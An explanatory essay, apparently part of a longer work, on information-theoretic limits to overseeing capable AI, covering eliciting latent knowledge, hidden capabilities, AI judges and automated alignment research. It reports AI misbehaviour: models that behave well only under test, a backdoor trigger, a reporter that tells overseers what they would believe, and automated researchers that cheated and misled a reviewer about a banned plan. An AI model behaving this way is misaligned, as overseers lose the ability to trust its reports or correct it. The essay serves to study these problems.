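When a chain lacks a fact about what a user wants, someone can ask her, but for other facts there is nobody to ask. Suppose an AI system designs a coating for a bridge's steel cables, and the deciding fact is whether the coating will last thirty years. A laboratory has tested it for two months, and no thirty-year-old sample exists. Or suppose a model has answered every test question honestly, and we need to know whether it would still answer honestly if nobody could check.

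### Two worlds with the same evidence

Imagine that the coating lasts in world A and cracks in its twelfth year in world B, and that two months of tests give the same results, with the same probabilities, in both. The engineer at the base of the chain sees the same things in either world, so her verdict comes out the same way. A helper who reads the results and her verdict is in the same position, and so is every evaluator after that. In the earlier notation, with Y for which world is real,

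I(Y;V) ≤ I(Y;X,S,W) = 0

If the two worlds are equally likely, the chain is right half the time, however long it is. More computation doesn't help, just as it doesn't with the missing consent records in the marketing email example.

The argument holds only if everything the chain has seen is the same in both cases, including what its models learned in pretraining. Background knowledge can still make one guess more likely to be right, for instance if nine in ten coatings of this type crack.

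If the evidence differs only slightly between the two worlds, evaluators can do only slightly better than guessing. Let δ be the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event the evaluators might observe. With even odds, the best possible accuracy is (1 + δ)/2. Suppose half of all models misbehave on one input in 10,000 and the rest never do. Evaluators who try 1,000 random inputs have a 9.5% chance of catching a faulty model, so they can be at most 54.8% accurate. With 30,000 inputs, the limit rises to 97.5%. But if the faulty model can recognize tests and behaves well during them, δ is zero however many inputs the evaluators try.

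### Checking and transfer

In 2020 Paul Christiano, who helped devise iterated amplification and debate, distinguished accessible from inaccessible information and described two ways a fact can be accessible.

People can reach a fact by direct checking or by transfer. If a model predicts what Alice will say tomorrow, anyone can check by waiting to see. In transfer, training on facts that people can check also produces correct answers about facts they can't. A model that predicts the next minute, hour and day may also be right about the next month, because both predictions rely on the same understanding of the world. Christiano wasn't sure whether long-term predictions transfer in this way. Accessible information is everything people can reach by repeating these two steps, since each fact they establish can help them check others.

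Getting a model to report what Alice is thinking is harder than getting it to predict what she will say. A model that predicts her words well probably represents her thoughts in some form, but nothing in its training makes it describe them. Trainers could reward it for consistent and believable answers about her thoughts, but it might then learn to give whatever answer will satisfy them. Christiano called this the instrumental policy, and it does as well as honest answering on every check the trainers can run.

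Transfer has another weakness. Even if a model's answers about Alice's thoughts are true, the trainers can't use them with confidence unless they can tell that the answers are true and not merely believable.

In amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a model, and the next model learns to imitate the result. Christiano thought this would narrow the gap between people and AI systems in speed and experience, but that AI systems would eventually have knowledge the procedure never produces. For example, an experienced engineer may be sure that some code will be hard to maintain and have no argument for it beyond years of correct predictions. A person and her model copies, working by explicit steps, might never reach such a judgment, while a model trained on enough data could have thousands of them. Christiano still considered amplification the best concrete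 strategy available at the time, but he doubted that it or debate would be enough alone.

### The model that predicts a tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an example where the model has the deciding fact, but training may still fail to make the model report it. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes camera video and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for plans whose videos do.

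Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering in its calculation. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads this calculation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

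Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's calculation into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in the room, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief has taken the diamond but the camera still shows it, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

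If people label 1,000 training cases correctly, both reporters score 1,000. If they mislabel ten of those cases, the simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the translator scores 990, so training favors the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it unclear which reporter would emerge with perfect labels, and they want a method that works even in the worst case.

In the bridge coating example, no evaluator had the deciding fact. Here the predictor's internal state may settle whether the diamond is there, and the data processing inequality would let a reporter pass all of that information on. But the training labels give no evidence about whether training has produced a reporter that says what is true or one that says what a person would believe, because the labels are the same for both. The two-worlds argument therefore applies to the reporter instead of the diamond.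 Earlier, weak labels could teach a strong model by indicating which of its existing concepts a task was about, but in the vault the labels fit both concepts equally well.

More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues recommend them as a precaution. But they expect that a capable enough system might find plans that fool all the cameras, and they think it would be needlessly dangerous for owners to have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system guarding it.

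### Testing a system that can tell more apart

The vault's owner judges a system that distinguishes situations she can't. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops a general theory of this position. It describes any agent by its partition, which groups together the inputs the agent can't tell apart. The agent's response, including any verdict it gives, is the same for every input in a group.

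In one of his examples, the inputs are worked solutions to a problem. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. The judge reads only the final answer, so it sorts them into ten groups of two. It sends a solution and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from what it sent.

- A model that reads both the reasoning and the answer passes every time by replying with a valid solution that has the same answer.
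- A model that reads only the answer passes with exactly the same replies.
- A model that reads only the answer and mistakes 8 for 3 gives one reply to both, so it fails on one of them.

Passing the judge's tests therefore shows that a model can distinguish at least what the judge can, but not how much more it can distinguish. Mahran proves this in general. A model that makes all the judge's distinctions can pass every test the judge is able to grade, provided each question has an acceptable answer. Such a model can also imitate a less discerning one exactly. A model that can't tell apart two inputs that the judge can will fail once the judge tests it on both.

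With a second judge who reads the reasoning, the two judges together can distinguish all 20 solutions, so a cooperative model can now prove that it reads the reasoning. But a model that hides this ability by always replying with a valid solution fails on the flawed ones, just like a model that can't read reasoning, so the judges can't tell concealment from weakness. An evaluator who treated failure on the original test as a sign of hidden ability would wrongly suspect honest weak models, which fail that test, and miss a model posing as the judge's equal, which passes.

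In this theory, adding an evaluator to a chain helps only if it distinguishes two inputs that no existing evaluator distinguishes, so adding another copy of the same judge doesn't help.

One limit of the theory is that it treats distinctions as all or nothing. It also assumes the hidden model can work out how to imitate a weaker one, which may be difficult. Any model that can copy its input counts as telling all inputs apart, even if it doesn't understand them, so passing tests like this one shows little about competence.

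Evaluators can also do more than ask questions. Mahran discusses experiments by Cameron Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to models' weights. Models told to do badly on a test often improved, presumably because the noise disrupted the concealment before it damaged the ability. The improvement was statistically significant in all 17 combinations of model and test. The theorem about perfect imitation doesn't cover this, because the noise changes the model.

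Another option is a source of evidence that the model can't influence, such as a log it can't write to. If the evaluator checks the sources against one another, a model that controls one of them can hide only what all the others miss. The model's own explanation is not such a source. Probing the model's internal state can provide one, but a probe that finds no trace of an ability doesn't prove the ability is missing, because the probe may give the same reading for different internal states.

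### How many verified answers can a judge replace?

Evaluators often want only an average, such as how often a new model is right. Because verified answers are hard to get, they collect many verdicts from an AI judge and use a small verified sample to correct the judge's bias. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half. The reductions measured in practice were smaller.

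Suppose the new model and the judge are each right 90% of the time, make mistakes independently, and never give the same wrong answer. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from its own. It marks 19% of answers wrong, but in nearly half of those cases (9 out of 19) the new model was right. Even with unlimited verdicts from this judge, an evaluator needs 526 verified answers to estimate the new model's accuracy as precisely as 1,000 would without the judge. The number is 714 if the judge is right 80% of the time, and 92 if it is right 99% of the time.

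The newest models are the most likely to lack a more accurate judge. If nobody can verify any answers of a certain kind, evaluators can't collect even half the usual number of verified answers.

Agreement between judges can sometimes replace verified answers. Suppose a yes/no question has even odds, and three judges are right 80%, 80% and 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The first two agree in 68% of cases, and the third agrees with each of them in 74%. Someone who knows only these agreement rates can calculate each judge's accuracy. But judges who are right 20%, 20% and 10% of the time would agree equally often, so the calculation also has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

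*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) develops a more flexible method that needs at least three imperfect measurements. Error rates may vary with the input, but the errors must be independent once that variation is accounted for. If independence is doubtful, as it may be for a panel of language models, the paper recommends methods that use verified labels when these are available.

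### Running it and measuring it

The most direct way to tell two worlds apart is to find a measurement that differs between them. *Interaction Scaling*, cited earlier for its use of the data processing inequality, tested this on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. With a budget of 20,000 tokens per task, reasoning for longer solved 73.3% of them. Writing several programs and using tests to pick the best solved 86.7%. Running the program and revising it after each failed test solved all 15.

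The failed tests could add information as well as computation, because they revealed the expected output, which the model may not have known. The lead over reasoning is uncertain, because one task is worth 6.7 points and a single run that gave reasoning a larger share of its budget also reached 86.7%. The same tests guided the revisions and determined the score, so the result doesn't show how the programs would do on other inputs.

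A measurement helps only with faults it can detect. When the model reviewed its own code once, it solved 13 of 15 tasks with or without a linter, which inspects a program without running it. Running the tests instead raised this to 14, at less than half the cost, though each setup had only one run.

In a clearer example, an AI judge looked at screenshots of 15 complicated figures and rated 14 perfect. A tool that read the exact position of every element found only three without layout faults. Some text ran past the edge of the page, where the screenshot cropped it off, so a figure with this fault could look identical to a clean one. Revising slides on the same judge's suggestions made their layouts worse, while revising them on the tool's feedback removed 73% of the faults the tool counted. Whether people would prefer the corrected slides remains untested.

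For the bridge coating, a chamber with heat and salt spray might distinguish the two worlds in months. This works only if fast ageing causes the same cracks as thirty years of weather, and nobody can check that transfer directly for a new material. If the system being judged can influence an instrument, such as the vault's camera, a good reading may reflect only that influence.

Some tests leave out facts that are hard to check. In *Interaction Scaling*, the model already scored 0.98 on factual research before any feedback. The paper explains that harder questions would have required facts the judge couldn't grade.

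### Scoring answers by what they share

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) used the data processing inequality to detect manipulation when there is no answer key. If two agents summarize the same document without seeing each other's work, their summaries share information because they have a common source. If one agent then distorts its summary using only what it already has, the inequality implies that the distortion can't increase the information the summaries share and will usually reduce it. An agent that wants a high score for shared information therefore has no reason to distort its summary.

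To estimate this, a third model, the critic, judges whether two summaries describe the same document. If it answers "same" for 90% of real pairs and 15% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that this difference is a lower bound on a form of mutual information based on total variation, a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) explains that the inequality holds for a family of such measures as well as for mutual information in bits.

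Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation because it is hard to certify from samples how many bits of information two texts share. Their theorem implies that with 1,000 pairs, a method that assumes nothing about the texts can't reliably certify more than about 25 bits, even if the texts share far more. Doubling the sample raises that limit by only two bits.

They tested the score on ten sets of translations, summaries and scientific peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses, following instructions to be faithful, change only the style, manipulate the content or make little effort. They measured success by how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one bad response, where 0.5 is chance.

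| Task | Same-source critic | Judge of quality, shown the source |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and summaries (nine sets) | 0.70–0.77 | 0.65–0.74 |
| Peer review (one set) | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, after disguising the text | 0.71–0.76 | 0.54–0.67 |

GPT-4o-mini served as both the critic and the judge of quality, with a different question for each role. The critic did better on nine of the ten sets, but at 0.75 it still ranked one in four comparisons wrongly. On peer reviews, it was barely better than chance.

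The four disguises, which included changing letter case, adding padding and inserting tags, all raised the critic's raw scores, by 0.03 to 0.11. The inequality limits how much information two responses actually share, and the critic only estimates that amount. Agents can also get around the limit by adding shared content that wasn't in their original responses. Robertson and Koyejo did not test agents that deliberately pack in details from the source to increase the overlap.

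They also state that the score measures information shared with peers, not correctness. On a set of news articles, summaries written by people averaged 0.64 and faithful summaries by GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.70, perhaps because the other summaries also came from GPT-4o-mini. The judge of quality did much worse on the same articles, scoring summaries that contained an invented conspiracy theory at 0.70 and those written by people at 0.23.

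Shared information can favor a false answer. Suppose several reporters watch over the vault, the video shows a diamond half the time, and the video is wrong in 10% of cases, equally often in each direction. Two human simulators always agree about whether the diamond is there, so their answers share 1 bit. A direct translator agrees with a simulator 90% of the time, so their answers share only 0.53 bits. If the other reporters are simulators, the translator gets the lowest score because it is right when the video is wrong. The inequality allows this because it guarantees only that a reporter who passes on everything it has will score at least as well as one who passes on part of it, and a yes/no answer can't convey everything. If most of the reporters were translators, the same scoring would favor the true answer.

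## Which claims about bootstrapping oversight does the inequality rule out?

Three proposals for overseeing AI include a bootstrapping claim, which is that a chain starting from limited judgment can reach reliable judgment of much more capable systems.

In recursive reward modeling, each agent helps the user evaluate the next. Leike, Krueger and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

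Christiano and two co-authors described iterated amplification in 2018. Each model learns to imitate a person working with copies of the previous model. Suppose the first model imitates her working alone, and in each later round she splits every question into ten parts, gives one part to each copy and combines the replies. If training works perfectly, after four of these later rounds the model gives the answer that a tree of 11,111 copies of her would reach (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000).

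The newest proposal is to hand alignment work itself over to models. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that it might want Claude to "directly align its stronger successors" once Claude does alignment research better than the best human researchers. In April, Anthropic had asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether language models could help align themselves.

### A base and a step

All three proposals have the form of a mathematical induction:

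- **Base:** the first evaluator judges correctly on some class of easy tasks.
- **Step:** if an evaluator judges correctly on its class of tasks, the next evaluator, which it helps to train or check, judges correctly on a harder class.
- **Conclusion:** repeating the step gives an evaluator that judges correctly on tasks far beyond the first one.

The inequality limits the base when evidence about the target exists only in the human, as with the user who had 1,024 possible preference profiles. A base for judging proofs needs much less from the human, who only has to recognize a valid inference because the proof supplies the other evidence.

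The inequality can also rule out a step. If the harder class contains questions that neither the material nor any new source settles, the next evaluator can't do better on them than the evidence already in the chain allows. But the inequality can't show that a step works, because an evaluator may have all the evidence and still reason badly or report dishonestly.

Bits are also a poor measure of an evaluator's trustworthiness, because they average over cases. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, the entropy of whether an action is catastrophic is only 0.0015 bits. An evaluator that approves everything is untrustworthy, yet it provides only 0.0015 bits less information per action than a perfect one.

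The number of steps matters too. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving trust, and nothing later catches a failure, trust survives ten steps about 90% of the time and 70 steps about half the time. Those failures would come from training going wrong, and the inequality has no bearing on how often that happens.

### Seven claims and their sources of evidence

| Claim | Target | Where information about the target enters | Gap |
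|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help can judge long proofs and programs | Whether the proof is valid, or the program meets its written specification | The proof or program, and the specification | Computation |
| Iterated amplification gives the answer a person would reach with far more time | That answer | The question, her way of reasoning, the model's pretraining | Computation, except for facts that none of these contain |
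| Recursive reward modeling lets a user judge work she could not judge alone | Whether the outcome is what she wants | The outcome and her feedback | Both |
| A few labels can teach a model someone's values | What that person wants | Her labels, and pretraining on what people in general want | Information |
| A model can improve by rewarding its own answers, with no outside signal | The right answers | The questions and the model's starting parameters | Computation, or information where these don't settle the answer |
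| Overseers can detect a model that hides its aims | Whether it would act differently if nobody could check | Its behavior in tests, its weights, and records it can't alter | Information with tests alone, mostly computation with the weights |
| Each trusted model can align its successor | Whether the successor behaves well in use | Tests and audits, the weights, and human standards of good behavior | Both |

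The inequality rules out none of these claims as they stand, only a stronger version of each that lacks any source that could distinguish the possible answers. Earlier examples include the user who gives only four bits of feedback, the marketing program without its consent records, and the model that recognizes every test while its testers see only its answers.

Access to the weights changes that last case. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular string of 20 letters. The weights determine whether such a string exists, so someone who has them has all the information about it. But there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings, so the obstacle is computation, and a tester who tries random prompts will in practice never find the right one. She needs a faster way to extract the information from the weights, which nobody can yet promise. Even with one, she might not know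 which situations the model will meet in use.

A claim can also move from one row to another when someone restates the target. Checking whether a payroll program follows its specification requires only the program and the specification, but checking whether it does what the employer had in mind also requires information about the employer's intentions. An assistant that finds every departure from the specification still can't report a wish the employer never expressed, so advances in checking code don't automatically carry over to judging whether the code is what someone wanted.

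### Does a closed loop have a direction?

Some writers make the opposite claim, that a system can't improve by recursion without outside help. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a careful version of this claim. The paper is mainly about whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs every program that could have produced the data, but its argument about self-improvement uses a simpler fact.

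Let Q be the distribution of a model's outputs, and train a successor R to predict samples from Q. The average penalty is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where D is the divergence of R from Q. Only D depends on the successor, and it is smallest, at zero, when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore a copy.

For example, suppose a model answers "A" to a question 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. A successor that does the same has an average penalty of 0.97 bits. One that answers "A" 90% of the time has an average penalty of 1.42 bits, so training pushes it back toward 60%, whether or not "A" is right.

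With a limited number of samples, the successor also drifts. If each generation copies the answer frequencies in N samples from the last, Zenil and colleagues show that a standard measure of diversity loses 1/N of its value per generation on average. With 100 samples, half the diversity is gone after 69 generations. Eventually the loop gives only one answer. In this example that answer is "A" 60% of the time, so the loop is no more accurate on average than when it started.

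This argument covers imitation but not every closed loop. Sharpening, coherence optimization and training on a model's most common answers use the model's own preferences to select answers, which gives training a direction without an outside signal. Zenil and colleagues allow for this in a sense, since they say that any objective that moves the successor in a useful direction belongs to the learning system and needs its own analysis. The important question is then whether the model's preferred answers tend to be right, and we can't determine that from their mathematical identity.

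Zenil and colleagues describe their thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem", and they accept that the data processing inequality doesn't forbid recursive improvement. They don't count self-play in chess as a closed loop, or a model that submits its proofs to a proof checker, because something other than the model decides what succeeds. They expect more difficulty when a system has to improve its own evaluator while it runs, which the induction in oversight requires.

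They also show that the outside signal can become a very small part of the training data. Suppose each generation mixes some outside data with the previous model's outputs. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, then by round 99 the share is 1% and only 1% of the model's original distance from the outside source remains. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they shrink too fast, and about half of that distance remains permanently. So a chain of evaluators could rely on a falling proportion of human judgments without drifting away from them, provided the proportion falls slowly enough. But it would converge on whatever the people say, including any mistake they make consistently.

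### Accessible information

If the inequality is true and yet permits so much, what does it contribute? Zenil and colleagues call it a ceiling and "not a method-selection theorem". To describe how methods under the same ceiling differ, they define accessible information. In the notation used here, it is

I_b(Y;X) = the largest I(Y;A(X)) that any procedure A can achieve within a budget b

A larger budget can only raise this quantity, and it never exceeds I(Y;X).

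They illustrate it with a list of n positions, one of which contains a 1 while the others contain 0. Someone who inspects b of them learns, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits about where the 1 is. The same formula fits a program of 20,000 lines in which exactly one line, equally likely to be any of them, is faulty. The whole program contains 14.3 bits about which line it is. A reviewer who reads 2,000 lines gets 1.6 bits, and one who reads 10,000 gets 7.6. If an assistant names the right line and she can recognize the fault, she gets all 14.3 bits by reading one line.

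The definition must restrict what counts as an output. Copying the data takes almost no work, and a copy has all the information of the original, so without a restriction an encrypted message would count as fully accessible to anyone who could copy it. Zenil and colleagues require the output to be the kind of prediction, description or decision under study. Xu and colleagues' usable information, discussed earlier, avoids the problem by measuring how well a particular reader can forecast the answer.

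One of their experiments does not separate new evidence from computation as cleanly as it appears to. They built 11,250 rules that each generate a string of 0s and 1s, and chose 48 as targets. Given only the first 16 bits of a string, a program that averaged the predictions of every rule that fitted those bits correctly predicted about 74.8% of the next 64, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. As its budget grew, the program could consider longer rules, and its accuracy rose although it received no more bits. But the program also had a list of possible rules that included the right one, which the network lacked, and this list is side information in the sense used here.

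Their other experiment shows an information gap clearly. A learner saw eight bits and then added one more in each of 14 rounds. When its own current rule supplied the new bits, its accuracy on the next 64 bits stayed at 53.8%, and it found the exact rule for 2.1% of the targets. When the experimenters revealed a randomly chosen true bit each round, accuracy reached 99.0% and it found the exact rule for 87.5% of the targets. When it could choose which true bit to see, both figures were 100%.

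The inequality predicts that the closed version fails. Identifying one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes 13.5 bits, but eight observed bits provide at most 8, and bits the learner makes up provide none. All three versions agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so a self-consistency check would not have revealed any error.

### What supplied the score?

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the plan of having AI systems align AI systems. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the small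 model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result.

Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, combined over three to five public test sets. The scores were combined with a geometric mean, which lowers the result when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap gives 40%, where an ordinary average would give 57%. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored.

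The evidence about what counts as deception or flattery came from the people who wrote the tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a test set. Some tests had fixed scoring rules, while in others a language model graded the answers. The agents saw only the test names and scores, not the questions.

That small outside signal was enough because it was needed only to choose among methods, and choosing the best of 150 takes about 7 bits. The methods came from published papers and the agents' own knowledge, and 74% of them trained the small model partly on text it had generated itself. Starting from an experienced human researcher's idea gave the agents no measurable gain. So people could leave the search to the agents but still had to define success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that without a test the agents would have nothing to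 optimize.

Other checks support the result. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a test set that no agent had optimized for. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimized for a single test set, the improvement did not generalize.

The claim that the methods preserved general ability is weaker. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still qualified because the rule rejected only drops too large for chance to explain. With only 200 or 300 questions in each ability test, that meant drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more.

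A second experiment tested one step of the successor plan. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8.

Here the score came from Petri, a tool in which one model stages conversations designed to provoke bad behavior and a model grades what happens. That is a much weaker base than a test with an answer key. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the audit that produced the 65%, so the figure may partly reflect what the auditing models reward or miss. The score could also be high because the trained model learned to recognize audits. The experimenters rejected training data that made the model more aware of being tested, which helps if their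 measure of that awareness is accurate.

The plan also depends on the researcher's honesty. Monitoring confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiment. Most were resubmissions of the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but eight involved misleading the reviewer about a banned plan. The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and it read the agents' private reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's misbehavior still tends to show up in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. If it stops being true, monitors would have to look for evidence of cheating in the model's weights, which are much harder to read than transcripts.

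### What would show that the step repeats?

One good result is only weak evidence for the induction, because the induction depends on each generation being able to produce the next. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines how researchers support claims of recursive self-improvement, meaning that a system gets better at improving itself. Of the 114 studies it found with working systems, 90 described those systems as recursively self-improving.

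They separate five claims that need different evidence:

- The final system is better than the first, on tasks and with graders that played no part in building it.
- Gains accumulate from round to round.
- Running the whole process again also produces gains.
- A later version of the improver is better at improving systems than an earlier one.
- That advantage itself grows over time.

Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks the researchers had not used to make any choices. Only 22% checked the results of two or more complete runs. The 60% figure is probably too high, because an AI assistant did the first reading of most papers. In a random sample that people coded independently, the figure was 45%.

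Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and scores each on 200 questions that the system gets right half the time. If it accepts every change that beats the best score so far, and the scoring errors are independent, it will accept about four changes and report a gain of about 9 percentage points. A test on fresh questions would show no gain on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner use unseen test sets to guard against this.

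The other theorem concerns graders that share a bias. Suppose the judge inside a loop favors long answers, and each of ten accepted changes adds one point of undeserved credit. An outside grader that shares 80% of that bias will measure 8 points of improvement where there was none, however many new questions it uses. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model judged its own answers during training. The share it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so using a grader from another company does not guarantee independence.

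The fourth claim is the closest to the induction in oversight. A fair test of it starts the earlier and later improvers from the same system with the same budget. Suppose instead that they start from different systems that both score zero, but the earlier improver's system can easily gain 80 points and the later improver's only 10 with difficulty. The comparison would then favor the earlier improver by a factor of eight even if the two were identical, and swapping the systems would favor the later one by as much. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran this test. In one of the four, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9. A similar study, AIDE², ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and its researchers called the result inconclusive.

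Chen, Wen and Kirchner make no claim about the fourth point and don't test it. Sonnet 5 trained a model, but nobody then asked that model to train the next one. To test that step, researchers could have Sonnet 5 and the model it aligned each train a copy of the same untrained third model, with the same budget and rules, then compare the two trained models using graders whose errors neither trainer shares. They could run this comparison now for faults that existing tests measure. But if no grader can recognize a fault, such as a hidden aim that never shows up in a test, the two models could look equally good whether or not the step had preserved trust.
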